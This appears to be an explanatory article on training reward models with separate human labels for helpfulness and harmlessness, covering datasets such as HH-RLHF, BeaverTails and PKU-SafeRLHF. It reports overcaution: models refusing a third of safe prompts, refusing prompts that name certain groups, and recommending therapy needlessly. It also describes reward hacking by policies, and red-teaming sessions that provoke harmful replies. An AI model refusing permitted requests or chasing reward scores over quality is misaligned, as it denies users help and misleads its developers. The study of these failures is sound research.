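# Training reward models on separate human labels for helpfulness, harmlessness and other dimensions

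## What a reward model learns and what a dimension is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are likely to judge better. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt and give an overall preference, meaning they pick the better response, all things considered.

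Some developers instead ask annotators narrower questions, such as which response is more helpful, which is less harmful, or whether the facts are right. Each quality that annotators judge separately is a dimension (papers also call it an "objective" or "attribute"). The labels for each dimension form their own dataset, and developers can train a separate reward model on each dataset.

A language model first learns to predict text, and all later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer like an assistant. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to write down. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reward models trained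 on human judgements matter most for preference fine-tuning, because no simple program can check whether a reply was tactful or would hurt someone. Labels written by language models do about as well as human ones in academic studies, but according to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### From example answers to a trained policy

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. Current recipes have many more stages, but the parts are easiest to see in this older one.

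1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is a supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT model.
2. The SFT model wrote several responses to each of a new set of prompts. The responses differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution.
3. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
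4. The researchers took an SFT model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead. This is the reward model.
5. A copy of the SFT model, now called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

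Step 5 includes a brake. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy's training maximises, on average,

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the original SFT model, and β is a number that the developers choose. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it used to be, that response loses 2.3β from its score. The brake is there because the reward model has learned from responses written by the SFT model and its relatives. Far from those, its scores are less reliable, and a policy can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly.

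Step 5 uses no human labels, so the reward can't reflect anything the annotators' labels leave out. Developers can return to step 2 and collect new comparisons with the improved policy, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from supervised models.

Lambert gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than write better ones: telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. Comparisons are also simple to collect and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, fit naturally into statistical models of choice. The same textbook warns against treating them as ground truth. Annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, and they may favour a response for being longer, or for sounding confident when it is wrong.

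### The Bradley-Terry model

The annotators supply choices, and the policy's training needs scores. Something has to connect the two, and it has to allow for disagreement: the annotators that Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

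P(first preferred to second) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds.

To train the reward model, developers look for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. In practice that means minimising a loss, averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset:

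loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the response that the annotator chose 1 higher than the other response, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The pairs that the reward model currently gets wrong have the most influence on training. The slope of the loss equals one minus the probability in the middle column, so it is 0.73 for a pair with a score difference of −1 but only 0.05 for a pair with a difference of 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

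Because only differences enter the formula, the scores have no natural zero, and adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero. A score of 2 means that about 73% of annotators would judge the answer better than one that scored 1, not that the answer is good or, on a harmlessness scale, safe.

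*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested whether the logistic curve matches people's choices. The researchers took comparisons the reward model had not trained on, grouped them by score difference, and counted how often annotators had picked the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the counts followed the curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning it was right somewhat more often than its score differences implied. The check covers responses similar to the training data, and the paper also found that scores became much less trustworthy once a policy had pushed them very high.

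*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses this method. It adds one linear layer to a 72-billion-parameter language model to produce the score, then trains the model for a single pass through human comparisons with the same loss. Training for longer did not improve the model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of its well-known weaknesses. The basic model does not allow for ties. It also assumes that people who prefer a first response to a second, and the second to a third, will prefer the first to the third, which is sometimes false. And it compresses every quality of a response into one number, so a reward model has to trade safety against helpfulness within a single score. Separate dimensions are meant to address this last weakness, but the others remain because a reward model for harmlessness usually uses the same formula.

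### Helpful, honest and harmless

Much of the literature on which qualities deserve their own labels starts from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts this among the most prominent and influential frameworks of its kind. The three definitions are roughly as follows.

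- Helpful: the assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, concisely, "as long as this isn't harmful". It asks for details when it needs them and steers the user away from an ill-informed plan.
- Honest: it gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt. When it claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities.
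- Harmless: it avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care over sensitive advice. What counts as harm varies between people and cultures.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they were simple and memorable, and acknowledged that the three were not independent. If failing to help someone counts as harming them, and harming someone is never in their interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion. They kept the two separate because people find it easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. They listed honesty separately because it seemed important enough to track on its own, and they nearly included a fourth quality, "handleable" (responsive to correction). A dimension in this sense is a distinction that somebody found useful. Other developers make different distinctions,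 and later datasets have labels for correctness, relevance or completeness.

The three also conflict with each other. Some conflicts are within a single person's interests, as when an honest answer hurts the user's feelings. The harder ones are between people, as when helping the user would injure someone else.

Honesty has been the hardest of the three to label. Judging it properly requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to determine what a model believes, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements are true. Bai and colleagues treated honesty as part of helpfulness. They told annotators that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. These difficulties are partly why most studies of separate labels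 use only helpfulness and harmlessness.

### One dataset for each dimension

A compact notation for all this comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, where it serves to introduce MODPO, a method for training on several dimensions at once. They write the labels as a list of datasets,

D = [D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ]

with one dataset per dimension. Each dataset has a matching reward model, r₁ to rₙ. In their safety experiments n is 2, and the list contains a harmlessness dataset and a helpfulness dataset. For questions with long answers they had a dataset of ordinary preferences and three more for relevance, factuality and completeness, which they combined two at a time.

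The labels in a dataset can take two forms. A pairwise comparison records a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to it directly. A per-response annotation records a prompt, one response and a mark for that response, which can be a rating, a category or an error flag. The InstructGPT annotators produced both kinds of label. They ranked responses, rated the overall quality of single responses from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response made things up, gave harmful advice or contained violent content. The rankings were used to train the reward model, and the per-response annotations helped to evaluate the finished models.

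A comparison doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, because the winner may only be the less bad of two bad answers. An annotation can mark both responses as harmful, or neither, but it may not show which of two harmful responses is worse.

Either form depends on a question that annotators can answer. Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful". They replaced that question with the narrower yes-or-no questions because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text.

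### An example: a partner's messages

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. Response A explains how. Response B declines and suggests talking to the partner about whatever is causing the worry.

An annotator who judges only helpfulness, meaning whether the response does what the user asked, picks A, while one who judges only harmlessness picks B because A helps invade a third party's privacy. The helpfulness dataset therefore records A as the winner, and the harmlessness dataset records B. With per-response annotation, annotators mark A as "harmful" but not B.

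*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar real example. The prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives an orderly answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness independently. They ranked the answer as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless, so the same pair went into both datasets with opposite labels.

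It matters that helpfulness and harmlessness are defined independently. Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness includes a proviso about harm, so under it A is arguably not helpful at all, and B could win on both dimensions. The data would then not show the conflict between the two, because harmlessness would already be part of the definition of helpfulness.

If annotators are asked for an overall preference instead, they have to weigh the user's request against the partner's privacy, and the dataset records only their final choice. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators pick A on helpfulness, 95 pick B on harmlessness, and 60 pick B overall. The Bradley-Terry model converts these splits into score differences of 2.2 in favour of A on helpfulness, 2.9 in favour of B on harmlessness, and 0.4 in favour of B overall. Two soup recipes, one a little clearer than the other, could also split annotators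 60 to 40 and give the same 0.4, so the overall labels don't show whether there was a sharp conflict between dimensions or a near-tie.

Overall labels can still be useful. A reward model is trained on the text as well as the label, so from enough pairs about spying and stalking it can learn that annotators tend to favour the refusal. But the labels don't record how much helpfulness the annotators gave up by choosing the refusal, so a developer who wanted a different balance would have to ask them again.

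The overall label also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Annotators should therefore prefer A under the training instructions and B under the evaluation instructions.

Separate labels avoid that problem, but neither of the resulting scores is safe to use alone. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness dataset would score A above B, and a policy trained against it would learn to explain how to read the messages. If the reward model is trained only on the harmlessness dataset, the policy may learn to refuse harmless requests. Whoever combines the scores must therefore do the weighing that the annotator no longer does.

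## Choosing the prompts and responses that annotators judge

In the example of the partner's messages, annotators judged the same two responses on both dimensions. Some developers collect labels this way, so each pair goes into every dataset. Others write separate prompts for each dimension. Annotators then judge helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on dangerous ones, and no pair gets both labels. This choice and the choice of models that write the responses both affect what a reward model can learn.

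### Separate prompts in HH-RLHF

The best-known dataset with separate prompts is HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They built it as follows.

1. A crowdworker chats with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. In a helpfulness session, the worker asks for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document. In a harmlessness session, the worker tries to provoke a harmful response, such as advice on planning a bank robbery. Developers call this kind of deliberate attack red-teaming.
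2. The worker sees two possible responses to each message.
3. In a helpfulness session, the worker picks the more helpful and honest response. In a red-teaming session, the worker picks the more harmful one. The worker also marks how strong the preference is.
4. The conversation continues from the response that the worker picked. A typical conversation produces about four comparisons.
5. The researchers drop comparisons with the weakest preference strength and give all the others equal weight. For harmlessness, the winner is the response that the worker did not pick.

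The researchers let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They selected workers for writing quality rather than agreement, and later found that workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The dataset grew in three stages, as the models that wrote the responses improved.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
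|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons therefore involve responses from the weakest model.

Step 4 also makes red-teaming conversations get worse as they go on, because the worker keeps the more harmful response each time, whereas helpfulness conversations tend to improve because the worker keeps the better one. Suppose a worker asks how to read a partner's messages and picks the response that explains how. If the next message asks how to hide the spying software, both new responses continue a conversation in which the assistant has already helped. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore how badly their models could behave, but they concluded that, after the first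 turn, it gave the models no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. They had hoped for something like a hostage negotiator, who explains what is wrong with the request and tries to talk the user out of it. But a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score.

Some of their early policies overdid harmlessness, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF partly solved this. For future datasets, the researchers recommended that workers pick the better response in red-teaming sessions too. However, when the researchers tried this early on, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful responses while picking the least harmful one, and made mistakes.

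### An audit of the harmlessness data

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the winning harmlessness responses. They read 400 conversations to draw up categories, then classified a random tenth of the 42,000 winning responses, reading each once.

| Category | Share | What the winning response does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
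| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Avoids harm only by failing: it is nonsense, repeats the question or misunderstands it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or insults a group, but the losing response was worse |

The sample is large enough that chance error is under two percentage points. The classification is a larger source of doubt, because the researchers did it themselves and nobody checked it with a second reading. They also counted a response as acceptable only if it refused or pushed back, even though some of the prompts were harmless. One asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, and a sensible answer to that could have been put in the wrong category.

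A reward model can learn from a comparison between two bad responses. But if only about one in eight preferred responses is good, the comparisons provide little evidence about what should score highest. The model may also learn to score confused responses highly.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested how the data affects three small, older language models. They fine-tuned each model on the winning responses and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe test prompts when trained only on the helpfulness data. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts, but also 34% of the safe ones, and the word "sorry" appeared in a fifth of its responses.

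These figures probably overstate the problem for RLHF. The models first learned to imitate the winning responses, including the confused ones, whereas a reward model only learns to rank them above something worse. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can appear in a reply that misunderstands the question.

The audit also found that the two halves of the dataset cover different subjects. Helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays, while harmlessness conversations were often about digital piracy, relationships or alcohol. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness half. In a test that changed only the group named in a safe prompt, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of prompts about African Americans and 20% of prompts about older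 people. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained an identity term reduced refusals for almost all the groups. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts from 61% to 49%, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing less often in general.

### How Meta collected data for Llama 2

Meta also used separate prompts for helpfulness and safety when training its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a collection of 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as in HH-RLHF. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two responses, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta gave them separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and for safety told them to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw out an unsafe response. Annotators picked the better response in both tasks, as Bai and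 colleagues had recommended.

In the safety task, Meta also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Without the safety labels, the pairs in which one unsafe response was preferred to another would look the same as the rest.

Meta excluded from its safety dataset any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it expected people to prefer the safer response. Some of the excluded choices were presumably mistakes, but others may have been real conflicts, in which the annotator picked the unsafe response because it was so much more useful.

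Outsiders know less about Meta's later models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, found that the follow-up work gave no information on how Meta used its preference data.

### Shared pairs in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had the same responses labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from red-teaming conversations, many of them from Anthropic, but kept only the first question of each. This avoids the drift towards harm but leaves the dataset without multi-turn conversations. The larger version of BeaverTails has 16,851 prompts with about six responses each. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to each prompt separately on each dimension, which gave 361,903 comparisons per dimension.

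The BeaverTails guidelines define helpfulness without regard to harm, so if a user asks for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and practical response counts as more helpful.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 44,600 prompts and 265,000 responses. The researchers wanted more control over the range of prompts than in BeaverTails, which had taken all of its prompts from the internet. They had language models write more than three-quarters of the prompts, using human guidelines and examples for each type of harm, and asked for three levels of severity, from minor to severe. The dataset also includes overall preferences, so researchers can compare one overall judgement with two separate ones.

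### Conflicts, missing labels and shortcuts

When annotators judge the same pairs of responses on both dimensions, a developer can count how often the response that wins on one dimension loses on the other. The developer can't do this if each dimension has its own prompts, because each pair then has a label for only one dimension.

| Dataset | Labels on ordinary requests | Labels on dangerous requests |
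|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Llama 2 | Helpfulness | Safety preference and safety labels |
| BeaverTails | Few such prompts | Helpfulness and harmlessness |

If a developer filled the gaps in HH-RLHF by scoring the red-teaming responses with the helpfulness reward model, those scores would be the model's least reliable, because it was trained on few prompts of this kind.

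When the two datasets use separate prompts, a reward model trained on both can also learn a shortcut. The type of prompt shows which dimension the label is about, so the model can do well by scoring the refusal higher if the request looks dangerous and the more useful answer higher otherwise. Bai and colleagues suspected that fitting their harmlessness data was mostly a matter of learning to classify harmful requests. *Llama 2* gives a related reason for training two reward models. A single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response.

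The rule is often right, since an assistant should refuse some requests and answer others. It fails when a safe request resembles a dangerous one. A question about killing weeds contains a violent word, and a question about a religious group may resemble red-teaming prompts that insult the group. The pattern of refusals in the audit is what we would expect if the models had learned this rule, but it doesn't prove that they did. Shared pairs make the rule less useful because the same prompt appears in both datasets, often with a different response preferred in each.

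Training a separate reward model on each dataset removes the need to infer the dimension, but each model is still trained on only one kind of prompt. To address this, Meta trained its safety reward model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with about 10% helpfulness data mixed in. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

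Using separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness lets a developer leave out a whole dataset. Anthropic did this for *Constitutional AI* (2022), training its starting models only on helpfulness data to get purely helpful assistants. Separate prompts also avoid pointless labels. If annotators judge both dimensions on every pair, they have to decide which of two soup recipes is less harmful, and their answers would be mostly noise. BeaverTails avoids this problem because nearly all its prompts are about possible harm, but a reward model can therefore learn little from its helpfulness labels about what makes a good recipe. Labelling both dimensions on a mixture of ordinary and dangerous prompts would cover more cases, but it would require more labels, and some would be wasted.

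### Where the responses come from

A reward model can learn from a comparison only through the differences between the two responses. If both contain the same false statement, the model won't learn to penalise it, whichever response the annotator picks. If every response comes from one model, the reward model may be unreliable on other kinds of text.

In one test pair used by Bai and colleagues, people wrote both the request, which was for help understanding US presidential elections, and the two responses. In the better response, the assistant admitted to not knowing the answer, while the worse one was a polished explanation with several errors. The reward model scored the polished one much higher. The researchers suggested that it made this mistake because its training comparisons contained only responses written by models.

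The simplest way to get varied responses from one model is to raise its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). At a temperature of 1.5, a word that is normally ten times as likely as another becomes only about 4.6 times as likely.

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues sampled responses from Alpaca-7B, a small SFT model, at a temperature of 1.5. They limited each choice to the 30 most likely tokens, and to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. Even so, some responses were garbled or meaningless. One badly chosen token can spoil a whole response, because the model bases each later token on the text so far. Garbled text is a particular problem for harmlessness labels, because nonsense is rarely harmful and annotators may rank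 it as safer than a clear but harmful answer.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues used three Alpaca models to generate one response to each prompt at the default settings and ten more at a higher temperature. They then removed garbled text with pattern-matching rules and kept good responses that were not too similar to one another. This reduced garbled and unclear content by 32% compared with BeaverTails.

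Using several different models gives variety with less randomness. In Llama 2's data, the two responses to a prompt came from different versions of the model, at varying temperatures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) sought more variety in *HelpSteer2*, an Nvidia dataset of 10,681 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts. They removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because their annotators could not judge these well.

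Each HelpSteer2 prompt has two responses, always from different sources. Three generations of Nvidia's models, with between 8 and 340 billion parameters, wrote 86% of the responses. Mixtral, another company's model, wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%. The original HelpSteer used a single model and four responses per prompt. The researchers reduced the number to two so that annotators would have less to keep in mind.

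Annotators rated every response on five dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The standard deviation of the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.98 in the first dataset to 1.27, but the increase can't be attributed entirely to the mixture of models, because the prompts and the annotation procedure, among other things, had also changed. The standard deviation for coherence fell from 0.77 to 0.65, because stronger models almost always write coherently. A set of responses can therefore vary widely on one dimension and very little on another, and a reward model can learn less about the dimension that varies little.

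### Sampling again as the policy improves

Even if the initial responses are varied, annotators need to judge new ones as training continues, because RLHF moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model learned from. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it never trains on the newer responses. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of training it had annotators compare responses from its latest models.

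Bai and colleagues tested whether comparisons of newer responses produce a better policy. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and another on the same number drawn equally from the three stages of HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. Since the amount of data and the training settings were the same, the improvement must have come from the newer responses. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and Anthropic could not repeat it for harmlessness because it had no harmlessness comparisons from its RLHF policies. The researchers also worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

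In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds and sampled new responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness in each round. The current model generated three to six different responses to each prompt, which gave annotators three to 15 pairs to compare.

Safe RLHF started with Alpaca-7B partly because the model gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. About 53% of its responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful. If responses are independent, about half of all pairs at that rate contain one harmful and one harmless response. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the rate fell to 2.45%, which would reduce the share of such pairs to about 5%. Safer models therefore produce fewer of the pairs that show the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. To find prompts that still elicited harmful responses, the researchers began red-teaming the model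 themselves in the second round and added the successful attacks to the prompt set.

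## Comparing two responses on each dimension

Annotators comparing responses to a prompt must judge one quality at a time and ignore the others, which people find difficult. While preparing to collect labels for Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote two guides to explain them. They based both on the detailed annotation guides for BeaverTails.

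### The two stages of BeaverTails

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues worked with 70 annotators from a data-labelling company. About 200 people applied, and the successful ones matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The annotators worked in two stages.

1. The annotator reads one question and one answer, and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, violence and self-harm. A pair that poses no risk in any category gets the safety label "safe". A risk in a single category makes it "unsafe".
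2. The annotator sees a question with several responses, each with its safety label from the first stage, and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Annotators who think a safety label is wrong can flag the response and rank it according to the label they think it should have. The researchers then check every comparison that involves that response.

In the first stage, annotators judge the question and answer together because a good answer can remove the danger in a question. Reading both also lets them catch replies that would seem harmless alone. For example, if a user claims that Jews control the global financial system, the reply "I agree!" is unsafe because it does not rebut the claim.

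False statements count as unsafe only if they concern safety, law or morality. One example in the guidelines wrongly describes the events of January 6, 2021, as an election in Ukraine but still gets the label "safe". A response that says drink-driving is illegal but tells people to drive slowly when they do it counts as unsafe.

Some of the rules reflect judgements that other developers might not share. The category for violence and incitement includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations, alongside arson and street shootings. Strong opinions on controversial subjects also count as unsafe. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

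### What annotators rank in each dimension

For harmlessness, the best response is the one that does most to remove the risk in the question without adding new risks. A flat refusal is safe, but a response that also offers advice, facts or legal guidance should rank above it. If two responses are about equally safe, annotators favour the one that is more neutral and balanced and carries less legal risk. A reward model trained on these rankings should therefore score a bare "I can't answer that" below a thoughtful refusal.

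When judging helpfulness, annotators ignore safety and consider only whether the response gives users what they asked for. According to the guidelines, law and morality are irrelevant and "what is important is to get the job done". Ji and colleagues give the example of step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine, which would be both helpful and extremely harmful.

The guidelines exclude correctness from helpfulness as well. If two responses seem equally helpful, annotators pick the one that is more persuasive, specific and credible. A convincing but invented answer about the date of a battle could therefore win on helpfulness, and it would not be rated less harmless, because the error doesn't affect safety, law or morality. Neither dataset would train a reward model to penalise it. Annotators may not have strictly excluded correctness, since the paper cites accuracy as one reason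 the methamphetamine answer is helpful.

### The rows for the partner's messages

In the running example, response A explains how to secretly read a partner's messages, and response B declines and suggests talking to the partner. In the first stage, A falls under privacy violation, which includes stalking and other intrusions into someone's personal life. A is therefore unsafe and B is safe. In the second stage, A wins on helpfulness and B wins on harmlessness. In the format that Dai and colleagues use, the two rows look like this:

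| Dataset | First response | Second response | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A (more helpful) | B (less helpful) | None |
| Harmlessness | A (more harmful) | B (less harmful) | A: +1 (unsafe); B: −1 (safe) |

A comes first in both rows because it is both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. The harmlessness dataset puts the more harmful response first because developers use it to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. A developer who assumed that the first response was always the better one would train a model to reward help with spying.

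BeaverTails has about six responses per prompt, so a single ranking produces many comparisons. Suppose there are two more responses to the question about the partner. C is a bare refusal, and D vaguely suggests looking at the phone while the partner is asleep. An annotator might rank the four responses A, D, B, C for helpfulness and B, C, D, A for harmlessness. That gives six pairs:

| Pair | More helpful | More harmless | Safety labels |
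|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | One unsafe, one safe |
| A and C | A | C | One unsafe, one safe |
| D and B | D | B | One unsafe, one safe |
| D and C | D | C | One unsafe, one safe |
| A and D | A | D | Both unsafe |
| B and C | B | B | Both safe |

The dimensions conflict in five of the six pairs. They agree only on the pair B and C, because the refusal with advice is both safer and more useful than the bare refusal.

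### Two choices that link the labels

The BeaverTails guidelines require annotators to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, and any other order counts as a logical error. This rule prevents a contradiction that Meta had to remove from its Llama 2 data, where some annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

It also means that the harmlessness ranking depends partly on the safety labels. In the table above, the labels alone determine four of the six harmlessness comparisons. Only the comparisons of A with D and B with C add information that the labels don't contain. Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the ranking. If an annotator wrongly labelled B as unsafe, C would have to rank above it. Each response in a set of six appears in five comparisons, so one wrong label can affect up to five of them.

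The rule does not apply to helpfulness, but the annotators can see the safety labels while they rank it. Some may be reluctant to call an unsafe response the more helpful one. Others may remember the instruction to ignore safety and favour the unsafe response too readily. Ji and colleagues did not report a test with the labels hidden, so we don't know which effect is larger, or whether either matters much.

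Developers could reduce this risk by having one group rank helpfulness without safety labels and another rank harmlessness. This would cost more, because two people would have to read every response. It also wouldn't stop the first group from noticing that instructions for spying are harmful.

Ji and colleagues put the safety labels first for a practical reason. For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single pass. They disagreed so often about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed especially about whether an incorrect answer was harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers rejected every batch from those two weeks.

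The researchers decided that the rankings were meaningful only if the safety labels were accurate, and that annotators would find 14 narrow questions easier than one broad one. After they switched to two stages, agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%. They gave up some independence between the labels to get usable data.

### Agreement between annotators

The larger release of BeaverTails contains 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, of which 99,734 are distinct. An average of 3.3 annotators labelled each distinct pair, so researchers can measure how often annotators agree.

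| Judgement | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety label | 81.68% | About 51% |
| Helpfulness comparison | 62.39% | 50% |
| Harmlessness comparison | 60.91% | 50% |

The chance figure for safety is how often two people would agree if they guessed independently and each called 45% of pairs safe, the share in the dataset. Annotators agreed far more often on whether a response was safe than on which of two responses was safer, partly because many comparisons are close. Two people can both label B and C as safe but disagree about which should rank higher.

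Agreement on comparisons is still surprisingly low, given that the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample. If two annotators each matched the researchers 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time on a question with two possible answers. That is almost exactly the figure for safety labels, but about 20 percentage points above the figures for comparisons. This may be because the researchers approved any ranking they found defensible, even if they would have chosen a different one.

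The harmlessness figure is also surprisingly low for another reason. If all annotators worked from the same safety labels, they would agree on every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. If only a quarter of the pairs were of this kind, agreement on the rest would have to be 48%, worse than guessing, to bring the total down to 61%. More likely, annotators saw different safety labels, so disagreements from the first stage carried over into the second.

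Dai and colleagues used the same two stages for Safe RLHF and got somewhat higher agreement, 69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness. Annotators still disagreed on almost a third of the pairs even when they judged a single dimension.

### What PKU-SafeRLHF changed

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues kept the two stages but expanded the list of harms to 19 categories. The new ones include cybercrime, copyright infringement, human trafficking and environmental damage. The list no longer has categories for misinformation or controversial topics, the two subjects of dispute in the early weeks of BeaverTails. Some categories still overlap heavily. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and the researchers found finer categories harder to keep distinct.

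Annotators also gave each unsafe response one of three severity levels. The number of categories a response falls into is a poor measure of severity, because a response in one category can be worse than a response in several.

| Level | Typical consequences | Who has to respond | Example for privacy | Share of unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited social effect, with no law broken | The people involved | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details | 13.5% |
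| Moderate | Serious damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional agencies | Disclosing someone's health records without permission | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm to groups | National or international bodies | Leaking millions of people's personal records | 14% |

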